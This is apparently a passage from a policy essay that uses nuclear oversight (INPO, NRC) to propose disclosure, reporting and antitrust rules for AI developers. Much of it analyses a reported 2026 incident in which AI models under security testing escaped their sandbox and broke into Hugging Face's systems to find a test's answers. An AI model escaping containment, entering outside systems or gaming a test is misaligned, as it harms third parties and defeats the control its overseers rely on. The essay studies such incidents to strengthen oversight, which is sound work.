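A law would first have to settle what companies can never keep private. In nuclear power, those things are events and violations. For AI, the list should include any case in which a model gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's system, even if it does little damage. It should also include each violation a regulator confirms and what the company must do about it. The public should be able to see which companies belong to the private body and when it last evaluated each of them, since publishing this would not discourage employees from speaking frankly.

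Publishing some details would help attackers. The NRC withholds security findings for this reason, but security is only one of its seven inspection areas. It is a much larger part of AI safety, so a broad security exemption could hide most of what matters. A narrower rule would let a company delay publishing an attack technique until others had fixed the weakness, but would not let it conceal that an incident had happened.

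The second choice is whether the regulator may read the private body's reports. NRC inspectors may, but only at the plant, and GAO's study found little sign that they acted on what they read. Access is still worth having, because an official who knows that evaluators are worried about a company's test environments can inspect those environments. Officials should record how they responded to each report, and the regulator should publish those records after a few years. The EU already has outsiders who could help interpret such reports. Members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

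A duty to pass on private findings is harder to design for AI. INPO makes sure the NRC hears about violations of federal rules, but AI developers have far fewer detailed rules to violate, so the same duty would cover very little. It would work better if the private body had to notify the regulator when a company left a serious weakness unfixed past an agreed date or could not show that it controlled its most capable models.

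The lowest grade, a 5, could also trigger a notice to the regulator. Under that rule, the NRC would have learned of Peach Bottom's grade in January 1986, 14 months before it ordered the shutdown. But the NRC published its own harsh assessment that June and still let the plant run, so a notice would help only if the regulator also had to respond to it. Evaluators who know that a 5 goes to the government may also start giving 4s instead, which is a reason to make a missed repair deadline a second trigger.

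If a company still refuses to improve, someone with influence over it has to know. INPO tells the company's board, its insurer and the heads of the other utilities. AI developers have no such insurer, and a developer's rivals might use the news to win its customers. An AI body should therefore take the problem to the chief executive, then the board, then the regulator, and tell other developers only what they need to protect themselves. This would lose much of the peer pressure that makes INPO effective, so the regulator would have to step in sooner than the NRC usually does.

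Founders should also agree at the start when to release old grades for research, because members are unlikely to volunteer them later. AI grades could come out sooner than nuclear ones, perhaps after three years, because models go out of date quickly. But ten companies with one evaluation a year would produce only 30 grades in that time, far fewer than INPO's archive almost certainly holds. Researchers would also need the written findings to check whether evaluators had noticed the weaknesses behind later incidents.

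The nuclear record is least helpful on antitrust law, under which a joint decision by rival developers to delay a model could count as collusion. In the safest design, the private body warns one company about a danger, that company decides for itself whether to wait, and only a regulator can order everyone to stop. Permanent staff should handle any plans or release dates that come up, so that employees borrowed from a competitor do not take them back to it. Sharing technical warnings is less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Mitch and colleagues want the government to clarify the legal protections for such exchanges.

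### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had instructed them to. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had entered outside systems during security tests.

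The table compares the events with what overseers modeled on INPO and the NRC might have done. The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Confidential channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet without permission | A warning to other developers within six business days, if the team sees its importance | Nothing, unless the law covers failures of containment |
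| 5 July | OpenAI responds to a related security problem; the leaders in charge do not know the significance of the earlier signs | A question about what became of the May warning | Perhaps an inspector's question about the cause |
| 10–16 July | Models enter Hugging Face's systems; Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | A request that every developer check its own tests | Nothing from OpenAI, which has not noticed |
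| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and announces its involvement | Technical details for other developers | A notice within hours of detection |
| 30 July–9 September | Anthropic discloses four incidents of its own | Recommendations that every developer must act on | A separate notice for each incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | A later visit to check that the remedies work | A written report, due by 17 September |
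| October–December | The European Commission questions both companies and prepares formal investigations | A grade that reflects the incidents | A finding with a published severity, then extra inspections |

The confidential channel would have been most likely to help in May. A prompt warning might have led OpenAI's leaders to tighten the company's tests before anyone outside was affected, and other developers to check theirs. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the episode was worth reporting. The people who later dealt with the July problem did not know its significance, much as staff at Davis-Besse had seen the rust and the acid without connecting them. An outside evaluator who interviewed the right team might have made the connection, but evaluators would visit only every year or two, so that would have taken some luck.

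Nuclear-style rules would not have made the public account much faster. OpenAI announced its involvement two days after detecting the activity and published its full report after 38 days, while a nuclear plant would have had 60. The longest delay came before detection, and a reporting deadline can't start until a company knows it has something to report. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

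But the first announcement left out a great deal. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its own controls might have allowed the incident. The outside investigation in August answered many questions about the models' behaviour, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

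OpenAI also set the period that the outside investigation covered, 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026). That left out the signs in May and the six days before OpenAI noticed anything was wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight* had singled out the second gap, between when Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and when OpenAI discovered it, as something the public needed to know about. OpenAI's own report covers part of both gaps, but an NRC inspection team would have chosen its own dates. This is probably the biggest difference that a real public channel would have made.

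### Did anyone have to report it?

OpenAI may have had no duty under American state law to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

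The July incident might meet every part of that definition, but each is debatable. It is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every means they could find. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show. They also point out that nobody can judge such questions without the information a report is supposed to provide. The NRC avoids this problem by requiring plants to report many events that harmed no one and judging their importance afterwards. If nuclear law worked like these state laws, a plant might have to report a melted core but not a failed emergency generator.

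European law probably covered the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about it. They argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that puts a company's internal tests outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as the law's first enforcement test.

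OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk says the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what each company has changed since. These are good questions, but the public has not seen the answers. On 6 December, nearly five months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the replies. That is not slow by nuclear standards. The NRC took about eight months to make its white finding against Waterford final, but it published its evidence along the way.

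METR has proposed a system closer to INPO's event reports. It wants companies to log cases where AI agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and to submit the most serious for deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies. A shared log would help most with minor incidents, which companies have little reason to announce but which may point to the same weakness at several developers.

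### Would a private body be cover for weak law?

Critics of self-regulation drew the opposite lesson from the break-ins. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the break-ins should end the illusion that "voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". An AI version of INPO could make that illusion more convincing. Legislators who did not want to regulate could point to its inspections, and nobody could easily show that the inspections were poor because the reports would be confidential.

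The nuclear record partly supports this objection. INPO's accreditation programme helped the NRC avoid writing a training rule for years, until a court required one. But the NRC already had the power to license, inspect and shut down plants when INPO began. American AI law provides few such powers, so a private body might replace public oversight before that oversight was properly established.

Legislators could reduce the risk by passing the public rules first and stating in the law that membership of a private body never excuses a company from public inspection. If they will not pass such rules, a private body that inspects companies may still be better than the present Forum, which does not inspect them. That body should publish more than INPO does, because no regulator would be reading its reports.

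### Would publicity make companies stop looking?

Supporters of confidentiality worry that a company required to publish every problem it finds will look for fewer. TEPCO avoided discussing severe accidents for much the same reason. Arnold and Llerena, who favour more disclosure, accept that badly written rules could have this effect. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments find can avoid reporting by assessing less, unless the law sets how thorough those assessments must be.

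Companies could learn the same lesson from the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own tests, disclosed what went wrong and now face formal investigations and possibly large fines. A developer that never checked its records would have had nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena note that, while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

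The same events are also evidence against the strong form of this worry. Anthropic published its incidents after seeing how much criticism OpenAI had received. Publicity also brought in outside experts, including employees of rival developers, who quickly identified what OpenAI had left unexplained. A confidential report to a few companies would have drawn on far fewer people. Buie-Moltz (2026) argues for disclosing such incidents quickly in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

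The better remedy is to require companies to look for problems. A law could set a minimum programme of tests and make companies keep the records, so that they couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying ignorant. It could treat a problem more leniently if the company found and reported it, as the NRC does, and punish concealment much more heavily than the original fault. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would suit near misses that affected nobody outside the company, but not the July break-in, because Hugging Face and its users needed to know whose models had been in its systems.
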